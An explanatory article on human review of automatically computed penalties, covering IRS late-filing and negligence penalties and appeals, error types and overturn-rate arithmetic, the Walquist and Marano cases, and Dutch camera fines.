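# Human review of automatically computed penalties and decisions

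## How a computed penalty and its appeal stages work

Tax offices, traffic authorities, benefit agencies, compensation funds and online platforms leave many of their decisions to software. A *computed decision* is a penalty, payment or ruling that software works out from the recorded facts before any person has considered the case. The result then goes to the person concerned.

A person can review a computed decision at two points. Under *prior approval*, a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Under *review on request*, a person examines it only if the affected person challenges it. Review on request costs much less, because most people who receive a fine never dispute it. But it relies on the people harmed by mistakes to get them corrected, and most of the disagreement about such designs is about this reliance.

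### A late tax return

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, reviews large numbers of computed penalties on request. In a hypothetical case, a taxpayer's tax for 2025 is $9,000. Her employer withheld $5,000 and she has no credits, so she owes $4,000. Her return was due on April 15, 2026, but she files it and pays on July 10.

The program needs only a handful of recorded facts: the due date, the date of filing, the tax on the return, any credits, and the payments with their dates. The rule it applies comes from section 6651 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Failure to file tax return or to pay tax*. Late filing costs 5 percent of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25 percent. Late payment costs 0.5 percent a month, also up to 25 percent. When both run in the same month, the late-payment charge comes off the late-filing charge, so the two together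 make 5 percent and not 5.5. The IRS gives the same split, 4.5 plus 0.5, in *Will I be charged interest and penalties*. April 15 to July 10 is two full months and part of a third, which counts as three:

- late filing: $4,000 × 4.5% × 3 = $540
- late payment: $4,000 × 0.5% × 3 = $60
- together: $600

For a return due after the end of 2025 and filed more than 60 days late, the late-filing penalty is also subject to a minimum of $525 or the whole of the unpaid tax, whichever is less, according to the IRS's *Failure to file penalty*. Her $540 penalty is $15 above that minimum. If she had owed $3,800, the same calculation would have given $513, and the minimum would have raised the penalty to $525. If she had filed on July 16, a fourth month would have begun and the total would have been $800. Interest is charged on top and compounds daily.

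Up to this point nobody at the IRS need have looked at her file, since the general rule that a supervisor approves each penalty in writing does not cover this one. (Assume too that she filed late once in the previous three years. Otherwise she might escape through the relief for punctual taxpayers that the IRS is now making automatic, as it explains in *Automatic Exemption from Penalty* (2026).)

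The bill typically arrives as a CP14, the most common first notice of a balance due. It states the tax, interest and penalties owed and asks for payment within 21 days, according to *Notice CP14* from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers in difficulty. By law, the IRS must also name each penalty, cite the section of the Code it falls under and show the computation. If she has not paid in full within 60 days, the IRS can start collecting, according to the Service's *What to do if you receive an IRS balance due notice*.

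### From the first letter to the court

If she thinks the $600 is wrong, she can call the number on the notice or send a signed letter, with documents, that names the penalty and gives her reasons. An IRS employee then considers the grounds for relief in the order set by *20.1.1 Introduction and Penalty Relief* (2025), part of the agency's penalty handbook for staff. The employee looks first for IRS errors to correct, then for exceptions in statute or regulation, then for administrative waivers, and last for "reasonable cause", which means that she took ordinary care and still could not comply.

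If the IRS rejects her written request, she generally has 30 days from the date of the rejection letter to appeal to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, according to the IRS. The IRS's *Requesting an appeal* shows that a form or a brief written statement is enough. An Appeals employee usually hears her case by telephone or letter. For penalties that come from the agency's large processing centres, the employee generally finishes within 90 days, according to the office's manual, *8.11.4 Penalty Appeals (PENAP)* (2025). The employee reviews the grounds again and may add one that the first reviewer could not use, the "hazards of litigation", meaning the risk that the government would lose in court. The employee can remove all, part or none of the penalty, and a manager signs off on the decision.

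The last stage is a court. US law lets people contest some tax charges before they pay, but many penalties are excluded, and hers normally would be. She would usually pay the penalty, claim a refund, and sue within two years if the IRS disallows the claim.

At each stage, the taxpayer must do most of the work of proving her case. Under the Code, the penalty applies "unless it is shown" that the failure had reasonable cause and did not come from wilful neglect, and she must show both. She sends a copy of her proof of filing to prove that she filed on time, and a cancelled cheque, front and back, or something equivalent to prove that she paid on time. Appeals staff may give her general guidance on what counts as reasonable cause, but to protect their neutrality, the IRS forbids them to ask her for specific documents or to develop her case for her. As a result, they may not tell her which document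 she needs, even if they know.

Disputing a penalty does not in itself suspend the debt. Interest runs until the person pays, and a request for reconsideration does not reset the dates on the notice. A successful dispute also cancels the interest on the penalty, but a person who loses after a year owes an extra year's interest. Challenging collection measures requires a separate appeal.

*Internal review* is reconsideration by the body that issued the decision. An *independent appeal* goes to a separate body, such as a tribunal or court. The Office of Appeals has features of both. It has its own staff and a statutory duty to be impartial between government and taxpayer, but it is part of the IRS, so on the strict definition her first independent appeal is the lawsuit.

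*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) uses Australian administrative law as a model for appeals against algorithmic decisions. The agency first reviews its own decision. An outside tribunal can then review the facts, law and policy and substitute a new decision. Finally, a court can review only whether the decision was lawful, and it sends an unlawful decision back to the agency.

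The tribunal conducts a *fresh review*, in which the reviewer decides the case anew without deferring to the computed result. The court's task is narrower and offers no remedy to a person whose penalty is lawful but mistaken. Running the same program again on the same facts is not fresh review either. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm or a human should carry out an internal review, and whether an algorithm would simply reach the same decision. Using a human reviewer does not entirely solve the problem. Even a reviewer with full power to decide afresh may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence against it.

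### Three kinds of error

The $600 penalty could be wrong because a recorded fact is wrong, because the rule or the code is wrong, or because the case calls for a judgement that the software could not make, and each of these problems needs a very different remedy.

A program can work as designed and still charge a penalty in error because the record it uses is wrong. In an example from the IRS handbook, a taxpayer complains of a late-payment penalty and sends proof of a payment made on April 15, 2019, the due date. A search shows that the IRS had credited the money to a different account period. An employee moves the payment to the right period and the computer automatically reverses the penalty, so nobody has to decide whether to grant relief.

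Penalties can also be computed from the wrong date. A return that arrives late counts as on time if it was postmarked by the deadline with the correct address and postage. The staff who stamp returns are therefore supposed to check the envelope, but they cannot see whether the taxpayer has an extension, according to the IRS's *20.1.2 Failure To File/Failure To Pay Penalties* (2025). Late-filing penalties on returns mailed on time are a familiar enough mistake that the IRS has a standing code for removing them.

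A *systemic error* is a fault in the rule, code, data or model that produces the same mistake in many cases. If a programmer forgot the offset between the two penalties, for example, the taxpayer's bill would be $660: $600 for late filing and $60 for late payment. The facts on the bill would all be true, so an official who checked her dates and payments would find nothing wrong. The taxpayer would notice the extra $60 only if she knew about the offset or recalculated the bill from the statute. Everyone else who filed and paid late that season would be overcharged in the same way, except those already on the minimum penalty, whose bills work out differently.

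Real systemic errors have been far larger. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, cites Michigan's MIDAS system, which charged more than 40,000 people and billed them about five times their original benefits; 93 percent of the charges turned out to be wrong. He also cites Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering benefit overpayments, and blames flawed data, false factual assumptions and mistaken views of the law. Robodebt shows that the categories can overlap in a single program, since a false assumption about people's incomes, once written into the code, is both a factual error in each file and a faulty rule in the system.

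Lyons and colleagues warn that individual appeals may never reveal a fault of this sort. Each reviewer sees one file, and the pattern is visible only across thousands. To find such faults, they suggest audits in which outsiders measure how a system performs against stated goals.

With the third kind, the software may have done everything correctly. Suppose the taxpayer spent April, May and June in hospital. The date, rule and sum are all right, but the penalty should probably still be cancelled because the program didn't have the facts that matter. Adding a box for "illness" would not be enough. IRS staff have to ask how long and how severe the illness was, how it prevented her from filing, whether her other obligations suffered as well, and how soon she dealt with her taxes once she recovered. The handbook's list of acceptable explanations is expressly open-ended. Two careful officials could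 disagree about a taxpayer who was in hospital but paid her rent on time throughout.

The distinction is not strict in practice, since IRS staff use a software tool, the Reasonable Cause Assistant, for some requests for relief. But staff must resolve discrepancies in the account before they consider any such request. A taxpayer who paid on time but whose payment was misdirected should not have to explain a late payment.

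### Systems a person can check, and systems a person cannot

This is manageable for the tax penalty because the program is a *rule-based system*, which is software that applies written rules to recorded facts. The taxpayer and the reviewer can each repeat the calculation by hand, and if their figures differ from the computer's, they can find the step where the difference arises.

A *learned model* gives them no such list of steps. It is software that turns inputs into outputs in a way its makers fitted to data instead of writing down as rules. A benefit agency might, for instance, give a program thousands of past claims with their outcomes and let it find the combination of features that best predicts fraud. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, so asking whether the program applied it correctly has no plain meaning. One can still ask whether the inputs were true and whether the predictions are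 good on average, but neither answer would explain why the model flagged a particular claimant.

An *opaque model* is one whose reasons for a result the affected person or the reviewer cannot establish, because of secrecy, complexity or both. A learned model can be legible if it has four inputs and published weights, and even a simple formula is opaque if its owner refuses to disclose it. Houston's school district used a statistical method called EVAAS to rate its teachers and ended some of their contracts. The company behind EVAAS treated the source code and methodology as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union sued, arguing that without this information they could not meaningfully challenge the loss of their jobs. In Lyons and colleagues' account of the case, secrecy was the obstacle. Publishing the code would have removed it, whereas publishing the weights of a very large model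 might not help a reader understand its results.

The three kinds of error still occur with such models, but they are harder to tell apart. A score that looks wrong may come from a bad record, a model that is wrong about a whole class of people, or a circumstance the model was never built to weigh. In the late tax return example, a clerk can usually tell which kind of error occurred.

### The arithmetic of correction

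Under review on request, a wrong decision gets corrected if two things happen: the person appeals, and the appeal succeeds. So

share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

In a hypothetical example, a tax authority issues 1,000,000 computed penalties, of which 30,000 are wrong. About 10 percent of the people with wrong penalties appeal, and 60 percent of those who appeal win. About 2 percent of the people with correct penalties also appeal, and 5 percent of those who appeal win.

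| Invented example | Penalties | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly penalised | 30,000 | 3,000 (10%) | 1,800 (60% of appeals) |
| Rightly penalised | 970,000 | 19,400 (2%) | 970 (5% of appeals) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 22,400 (2.24%) | 2,770 (12.4% of appeals) |

The authority corrects 1,800 of its 30,000 errors, or 6 percent, because only 10 percent of wrongly penalised people appeal and reviewers recognise 60 percent of the wrong penalties they see. The other 28,200 people pay money they do not owe. If reviewers recognised every wrong penalty they saw, the share corrected would rise only to 10 percent. Doubling the number of wrongly penalised people who appeal, with reviewers no better than before, would raise it to 12 percent.

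Agencies more often publish the two figures in the bottom row. The *appeal rate* is the share of the people affected who challenge the decision, here 2.24 percent. The *overturn rate* is the share of challenged decisions that are changed on review, here 2,770 out of 22,400, or 12.4 percent. The overturn rate does not measure how often the software errs or how well the appeals work. In the example, where the error rate is 3 percent, using the overturn rate in its place would overstate the software's errors about fourfold, and using it as the correction rate would make the appeals look about twice as good as they are.

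The overturn rate can also stay the same while the number of corrected errors changes. If rightly and wrongly penalised people both appealed half as often, perhaps because the notice had become harder to understand, the overturn rate would remain 12.4 percent, but the number of corrected errors would fall from 1,800 to 900. If the authority instead introduced a fee that deterred every rightly penalised person and, improbably, no wrongly penalised person, the rate would rise to 60 percent. The press would treat that as alarming, though the software would make the same mistakes as before and reviewers would still correct 1,800 of them.

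The count also depends on the 970 successful appeals by rightly penalised people. If these are mistakes and not deliberate leniency, the authority ends up with 28,200 uncorrected penalties and 970 wrongly cancelled ones, a total of 29,170 wrong results compared with the 30,000 it started with. Some of the 970 may be hard cases in which reasonable officials differ, so it is doubtful whether those people were "rightly penalised". This mostly affects the third kind of error, where officials can't settle who was right by recalculating.

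The formula treats each case separately, so it can understate or overstate how much of a systemic error gets corrected. If a taxpayer proves that the program left out the offset, the IRS could recompute every affected account and correct many thousands of bills after one successful appeal. A clerk could also refund her $60 and leave the code unchanged. An overturn rate counts one success in both cases. It also may not include corrections like the one in the handbook example, where the penalty was removed once the missing payment turned up, without a ruling on a request for relief.

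An agency has to recheck a random sample of its penalties, including those nobody challenged, to learn the most important number, the 30,000. It cannot get this number from appeal files, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those penalised. Correcting a penalty later also does not undo all the harm. The IRS tells its staff to get the decision right the first time, reasoning that a wrong one damages voluntary compliance even if someone eventually corrects it.

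There are four main views on when a computed decision is acceptable. Some hold that an agency may compute first and review on request, at least where the rule is plain, the sums are modest and the appeal is genuine. Others would have software do the arithmetic but have a person decide matters such as reasonable cause from the start. A third, more demanding view is that human review should be a legal right. Pasquale wants people to have a hearing, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal in all but the most trivial or routine cases, and he would not let them waive these rights. The fourth view focuses less on individual decisions and more on controlling the system, by testing and auditing it and fixing the rule, code, data or model for everyone affected.

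## The case for computing first and reviewing on request

Tax authorities that let software decide first usually give a practical reason. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote in 2019 that for routine tasks, individual decisions would be "impractical, resource intensive, or simply unnecessary", given the legislation and published guidance. Lady Justice Asplin quotes the passage in the Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), a dispute over penalties that a computer had issued for a late tax return. HMRC was arguing that human decisions would cost too much and also, by calling them "unnecessary", that a person would often have nothing to decide.

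The IRS issued 33.5 million income-tax penalties to individuals, estates and trusts in fiscal 2022, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024). By fiscal 2024 the total had risen 30 percent, to 43.5 million. The breakdown for 2023 comes from the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence Penalties*, and the one for 2024 from the *2026 Purple Book* (2025), the Advocate's yearly list of recommendations to Congress.

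| Penalties linked to income tax, in millions | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Underpaid estimated tax | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| Late filing | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Bad cheques | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| All others | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 38.2 | 43.5 |

The four named kinds, which the IRS generally imposes by computer, make up over 98 percent of the total in both years. The National Taxpayer Advocate, whose job is to take the taxpayer's side, often criticises the agency's use of automation, but she calls it "justifiable" for late filing, late payment and estimated tax, where imposing the penalty is mechanical.

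If a supervisor spent five minutes on each of the 43.5 million penalties, the work would take about 3.6 million hours a year, or roughly 2,000 people working full time. A government could hire that many people, but the stronger argument against routine review is that they would find very little. A supervisor checking a late-payment penalty would see the due date, the payment date and the sum owed, which are the facts the program used. Those records might not show that the IRS had credited the payment to the wrong period, or that the taxpayer had spent the spring in hospital. The taxpayer knows these things and can add them to the file by appealing.

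The strength of this argument depends on how many errors a second reader could spot. Take again the invented authority that issues 1,000,000 penalties, 30,000 of them wrong, and corrects 1,800 of those on appeal. Suppose checking a penalty before it goes out costs $10 and hearing an appeal costs $200. Checking every penalty would cost $10 million, while hearing the 22,400 appeals would cost about $4.5 million. If 5 percent of the errors are visible in the file, checking catches 1,500, fewer than appeals do and at more than twice the price. At 6 percent, the two methods catch the same number. At 20 percent, checking catches 6,000, and the extra cost starts to look worthwhile.

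### Software compared with real officials

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr asked whether American public law would let federal agencies hand decisions to machine-learning models, and concluded that, with some care, it mostly would. For decisions about individuals, they used the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) for how much procedure the government owes a person before it takes something away. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including its costs. If software makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, a human hearing adds less protection but still costs money.

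Automatic decisions have to be compared with those of real officials, who get tired, vary from one office to the next, and may have prejudices they don't notice. A program gives the same answer on the same facts every time. If the answer is wrong, a programmer can correct it for everybody, whereas retraining several thousand clerks takes longer and works less well.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), examined the opposing claim that people are entitled to have a human decide. He considered four possible grounds for it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason about each case, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them supports a general right. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, that would deal with due process, privacy and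 discrimination.

All three scholars were writing about learned models, so they were defending something much bolder than a tax office program that multiplies a debt by a percentage. Their arguments also support computing first better than they support reviewing on request. If the software is more accurate than the officials, an official who overrules it on appeal may well replace a right answer with a wrong one. A tax office can reply that the person who appeals brings facts the software never had, so the reviewer has more information than the software did.

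The claim about accuracy also has to hold for the system in use. It did not hold for Michigan's MIDAS, whose charges were mostly wrong.

### The American exemption for computed penalties

When Congress required supervisors to approve IRS penalties in 1998, it exempted penalties that are calculated automatically. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. The exemption covers penalties for late filing, late payment and underpaid estimated tax, as well as "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

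The $600 penalty for the late return is in the named group, so no supervisor has to approve it, even if an employee calculates it by hand or someone sends a letter of protest.

Congress did not define the phrase about electronic means. The Senate Finance Committee's report helps somewhat. According to the IRS's proposed regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2023), the committee wanted the IRS to impose penalties only where appropriate "and not as a bargaining chip", and wanted managers to approve "all non-computer generated penalties". But that left doubt about a penalty that arises when a computer examines a return and finds it wrong.

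The leading case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019). Craig and Maria Walquist reported $94,114 of income for 2014, then subtracted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a deduction that does not exist in tax law. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefit. A program compared their return with what third parties had reported about them. The case then passed to software that the IRS designed to conduct examinations by mail, with little or no human involvement until the taxpayer replies.

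The penalty for a substantial understatement applies if the understated tax exceeds $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater, and it equals 20 percent of the underpayment. The software calculated $13,832 in understated tax and a $2,766 penalty. On July 26, 2017, it issued a letter that proposed both and invited a response. The Walquists did not answer. On August 30, before any examiner had reviewed the penalty, the software issued a notice of deficiency, which lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court before paying.

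Judge Albert Lauber held that the exemption applied because a program had determined the penalty mathematically, without an examiner. He thought the penalty closely resembled those Congress had exempted by name, which also follow a formula and are mandatory unless the taxpayer has an excuse such as reasonable cause. He found it hard to imagine a penalty that would qualify if this one did not. The statute requires the signature of the supervisor of the "individual" who made the determination, and here there was no individual. Lauber quoted *King Lear*, "that way madness lies," about the prospect of the court having to identify the computer's supervisor.

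Lauber's argument from the law's purpose is weaker. Congress wanted to stop agents from threatening unjustified penalties to make people settle, and he reasoned that a penalty no human has reviewed could hardly be used as a bargaining chip. He is right about that, but the committee also wanted penalties to be appropriate, and software can still get the amount wrong.

The program had calculated the Walquists' tax on the income that third parties reported, without allowing for the $6,466 that the couple had in effect reported themselves. When the IRS answered their petition, it reduced the missing tax to $12,220 and cut the penalty by $322, to $2,444.

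The Walquists had not noticed the mistake. They argued that US currency is not lawful money and asked the court to garnish the Treasury secretary's wages, and the court eventually fined them $12,500 for frivolous arguments. Their appeal corrected a computed error because it made the IRS look at the figures again. Anyone who simply paid a bill containing the same mistake would not have had it corrected.

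The U.S. Tax Court applied the exemption again that year to a company that had received a computer-generated penalty for filing its return late. The company objected that the IRS had excused its penalty for a different year on similar facts, but the court upheld the penalty. If the company's account was accurate, the inconsistency came from the decision to grant relief, the part of the process that usually involves a person.

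### When a reply brings a person in

The Walquists lost the protection of a supervisor's approval by saying nothing. The final regulations, the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), set out what happens when a taxpayer does reply. They cover penalties assessed on or after December 23, 2024. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It loses that status if

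- the taxpayer responds, in writing or otherwise,
- the response challenges the penalty or the tax behind it, and
- an IRS employee considers the response before the IRS assesses the penalty or issues a notice of deficiency that includes it.

A supervisor must then approve the penalty in writing, on or before the day the IRS sends a notice of deficiency, or before assessment if it sends no notice. The IRS reasoned in its 2023 proposal that once an employee has considered an objection, the penalty depends at least partly on that employee's choice.

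The regulations give an example of a reply that does not trigger a supervisor's review. A program finds income that a third party reported and the taxpayer did not, and it generates a notice proposing more tax and a penalty. The taxpayer has 30 days to contest it. He writes back asking only for more time, gets it, and sends nothing else. The computer then issues the notice of deficiency, and no supervisor has to approve the penalty because the taxpayer never challenged it.

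One commenter objected to the third condition, warning that the IRS could ignore a taxpayer's letter and keep the exemption, since no employee would have considered it. The IRS answered that its policy requires full and fair consideration of such evidence, and that its handling of correspondence was outside the scope of the regulations. It added that if nobody had considered the letter, there would be no individual whose supervisor could approve the penalty. This reading of the statute is hard to fault, but it offers taxpayers limited protection, because even one who does everything right still depends on someone at the IRS opening the letter.

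The rule was still in force in August 2026, under *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties* in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *IRS finalizes regulations on timing and authority required for supervisory approval* (2025), the accounting firm EY expected more litigation over section 6751(b), partly because the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision may encourage judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. The National Taxpayer Advocate also wants Congress to remove negligence penalties from the exemption, since negligence depends on a person's conduct and state of mind.

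### Signatures and computer records

Prior approval can offer little protection in practice. Under the IRS regulations, a supervisor's approval needs no signature and no particular wording. Signing a cover memorandum that mentions the penalty is enough. A federal appeals court once accepted a rubber stamp in place of a manual signature. The supervisor doesn't have to give reasons.

Some commenters asked the IRS to require digital signatures with automatic timestamps for electronic approvals. The agency agreed that these might be good practice but did not require them. Less than two years later, the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), published *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026). The IRS had reviewed more than 1,200 cases and found 13 that lacked supervisory approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Finds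 Over a Dozen Cases That Lacked Supervisory Approval* (2026). Seven of the 13 involved backdated approvals, and in those the IRS gave up more than $68 million in penalties. The sums were large, but missing approvals do not look common, at about 1 percent of the cases reviewed.

The software in the Walquist case logged a status code for each step. A reply from the couple would have left a code of 54, 55 or 57 between the first letter and the notice of deficiency. The log contained none of these, so the U.S. Tax Court could confirm that the couple had not replied. Backdating an automatic entry like that would take more effort than writing an earlier date beside a signature.

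The National Taxpayer Advocate would instead strengthen weak approvals by having supervisors approve penalties before the IRS first proposes them in writing. She wants approval to be more than a "rubber stamp" for cases in which the taxpayer objects. The House of Representatives has passed a similar bill. Her proposal would keep the exemption for mechanical penalties.

### Britain's missing officer

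A computer log records what a program did, but it may not show who decided that the program should do it. This became a problem for HMRC, which had sent notices to file tax returns by computer for many years. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer of the Board", meaning a tax official, gives these notices, and someone who has had no valid notice cannot owe a penalty for filing late. In a series of tribunal cases, taxpayers argued that no officer had given them notice.

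In *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that a notice need not name an officer but must go out under an officer's authority. HMRC had to prove that authority, and how much evidence it needed depended on the circumstances, including what the taxpayer disputed.

Peter Marano disputed the penalties HMRC charged him for missing the January 31, 2014, deadline for his 2012–13 tax return. The first penalty was £100. After HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million of tax in 2017, its system added another £574,422, or 10 percent of the tax. To show that he had been required to file, HMRC produced a microfiche record of the return form it had sent him and a computer record of his tax account. It produced no evidence to explain how any officer had been involved.

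The First-tier Tribunal accepted this in April 2020. It reasoned that HMRC staff must have programmed the system, since it was not credible that an artificial intelligence was setting its own parameters at HMRC in 2013. The Upper Tribunal called that speculation. Marano would have won because HMRC had not shown that its officers chose the criteria for sending notices, or even whose computers produced the penalties, and the evidence in *Rogers and Shaw* had revealed that HMRC outsourced some of this work.

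But by then Parliament had changed the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows HMRC to do anything an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. The section is treated as always having been in force. Only people who had won on this point before March 11, 2020, still benefit from the old rule.

Marano's lawyers argued that, under the section, an officer still had to take the decision and the computer could only finish the paperwork. The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected this narrow reading in July 2024. Asplin pointed out that the section covers "anything" an officer can do, and that Parliament would have amended an older provision on clerical work if that was all it meant to cover. HMRC now has to prove only that the notice came from HMRC, which Marano did not deny.

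So the power is not limited to clerical automation, but Asplin said that "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence." She did not define the term, and she recorded that both sides agreed HMRC has no computers that make decisions themselves. She also said the court was not deciding whether the section would permit a fully automated process with no human involvement. The appeal did not depend on her remark about artificial intelligence, so a later court might not feel bound by it. The judgment firmly supports software that applies rules set by people at HMRC, but an authority that wanted a learned model to decide whom to penalise could not safely rely on it.

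### Making the practice lawful after the event

In a ministerial statement of October 31, 2019, the government said that the law had always authorised HMRC's practice and that new legislation would put this "beyond doubt". If the notices were lawful, it is not obvious why Parliament had to say so retrospectively in section 103. If they were not, people who had paid penalties they did not legally owe lost the chance to get their money back.

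The best defence of the section is that the defect did not affect whether anyone deserved a penalty. Parliament had fixed the amounts. Marano had received the form and had not returned it on time, and an officer's name in HMRC's files would have made no difference to him. Cancelling penalties on this ground would have rewarded the late filers who litigated and done nothing for those who had paid. Parliament also did not disturb the outcome for people who had already won their cases, and the cut-off in the Act was more than four months later than the one HMRC had first proposed.

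This defence addresses fairness between taxpayers better than it addresses accountability. The old rule let a person make HMRC show that an official was responsible for the program. When Marano used it, HMRC had no evidence, and Parliament then removed that requirement. The change matters little when the program calculates correctly, but it matters a good deal when the rule in the program is wrong and somebody has to answer for it.

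But an authority can compute first without any of this. Congress wrote its exemption almost two decades before the Walquists received their letter. The IRS did not tell its staff explicitly until 2018 that the exemption covered penalties like theirs, and the regulations came only in 2024. Britain could have authorised computed notices for the future and required HMRC to record which official had approved the program.

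### Dutch camera fines

The Netherlands settled the legal basis for its traffic fines in advance with a 1989 act, often called the Mulder Act, which took minor traffic offences out of the criminal courts and made them punishable by administrative fines. For speeding, a roadside camera records the speed and the number plate. Computers match the plate to the vehicle register and look up the fixed fine for that excess speed, and the Central Judicial Collection Agency sends the fine to the registered keeper.

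The Dutch legislature also changed what the authorities have to establish. Cameras record plates well but identify drivers poorly, so the keeper is liable whoever was driving, with narrow exceptions, such as theft, that the keeper must raise. This makes the fine easy to compute, but it disregards who was driving, which is a relevant fact. A keeper who lent the car to a friend has to recover the money from the friend.

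A keeper who contests a fine appeals first to the public prosecutor, normally within six weeks. The prosecutor belongs to the enforcement side, so this stage is closer to internal review than to an independent appeal. The next appeal goes to a district court judge, and for larger fines the keeper must first deposit the money as security. Above a certain amount, either side can take the case to the Court of Appeal in Leeuwarden.

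European human rights law accepts this arrangement if the person can take the decision to a court that offers a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights stated this condition in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), where it recognised that the large number of minor traffic offences gives states a good reason to let administrators punish them. In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), it rejected a complaint from a car's keeper who said he had not been driving, partly because he had access to such a court.

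Camera fines suit review on request unusually well, because the keeper can ask for the photograph and see whether the car is his. The photograph makes a misread plate easy to prove, but it would not show that a badly calibrated camera had overstated every driver's speed.

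## The case for computing the arithmetic and leaving judgement to people

A Dutch camera fine is easy to compute partly because it doesn't depend on whether the car's keeper was careless. For penalties that do depend on carelessness, many people prefer to have software settle whatever is mechanical and a person settle fault, discretion and individual circumstances before the decision takes effect. A task is *mechanical* if any two competent people with the same records and the same rule would reach the same answer. It is *evaluative* if they have to weigh something the rule leaves open, such as whether somebody's effort was reasonable.

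The National Taxpayer Advocate accepts computed penalties for late filing and late payment, but she wants a person to decide every case of negligence.

### Negligence by computer

US tax law imposes a penalty of 20 percent on any underpayment caused by negligence, which includes failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply. The IRS imposes some of these penalties through its Automated Underreporter program, which compares tax returns with reports from employers, banks and other payers. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, the program proposes the penalty when the data suggest that a taxpayer has left out income reported by payers for a second year in a row.

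Suppose a man leaves $1,200 of bank interest off his return, having made a similar omission the year before. At a tax rate of 22 percent he owes another $264, and the negligence penalty is $52.80. The understatement penalty that the Walquists received can't apply to him, because his missing tax is far below $5,000. His penalty therefore depends entirely on whether he was negligent. (The two penalties sit side by side in the Code, and both were at issue in *Triggs*, a case that Procedurally Taxing's *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?* discusses.)

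The program's check shows that the bank filed a report and that the interest is missing from the return. It does not show whether the report went to an old address, whether the bank got the figure wrong, or what the taxpayer did to get his return right. The National Taxpayer Advocate argues that an employee has to consider his state of mind, efforts and motives. She wrote in *Legislative Recommendation #34* of her 2025 list that a computer cannot do this. In the 2026 edition she wrote that she believes a computer cannot do it "accurately", a weaker claim that evidence could overturn.

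Some of her examples are stronger than others. The bank's report and the tax return each carry an address, so a better program could compare the two and hold back the penalty when they differ. A wrong figure from the bank is harder for a program to detect, but an employee reading the file would not see it either. The employee's advantage is that she can ask questions and make sense of an answer that no programmer anticipated.

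A regulation supports the IRS by treating the omission of income shown on a payer's report as "strongly" indicating negligence. In 2007 the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel went further, advising that the IRS may propose and then assess the penalty when no other evidence suggests that the omission was not negligent. This is not unreasonable, since the taxpayer normally gets a copy of the report and has made the same mistake twice, and courts often infer states of mind from conduct. But the program doesn't look for evidence in the taxpayer's favour, so the lawyers' condition is met whenever he fails to write in.

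### What silence shows

If a taxpayer contests the penalty, an employee and then a supervisor become involved. The Advocate gives several reasons why a taxpayer might not contest it. He may have moved and never received the notice, or put it aside and missed the deadline. He may also have agreed that he owed the extra tax without realising that he had to reply to avoid the penalty, in which case the IRS ends up treating his cooperation as a sign of negligence.

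An invented example shows how little silence can prove. Suppose the IRS writes to 1,000 people, 600 of whom were negligent, and that 70 percent of the negligent people and 50 percent of the innocent ones never answer. The silent group then contains 420 negligent people and 200 innocent ones. About 68 percent of the group were negligent, only eight points more than the 60 percent among everyone who got the letter. If just 10 percent of the innocent people had stayed silent, the figure would be 91 percent. The lawyers' inference therefore depends on how often innocent people reply, which the IRS can't learn from the replies it receives.

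The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), a campaign group, complained in its comments on the IRS's regulations that, under the exemption for computed penalties, the first human to see one is the taxpayer.

The argument from cost is strong for late payment but much weaker for negligence. In fiscal 2024 the IRS charged about 0.7 million penalties outside the four mechanical kinds. Even if all of them had been for negligence and an employee had spent half an hour on each, the work would have taken about 350,000 hours, or fewer than 200 people working full time. The true number of hours must be lower. But half an hour of an official's time may well cost more than $52.80, so the IRS would probably stop charging the smallest negligence penalties.

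The Advocate accepts that a computer may penalise a taxpayer for filing late before anyone considers his excuse, but she does not accept this for negligence. Yet someone who filed late because he spent the spring in hospital may be blameless too. The distinction comes from how Congress wrote the two penalties. A late return is enough to trigger the late-filing penalty, and the taxpayer has to raise reasonable cause as an excuse. Negligence requires fault, so there is nothing to excuse until somebody has found fault. The distinction is legally sound, but a blameless person who never replies pays in both cases.

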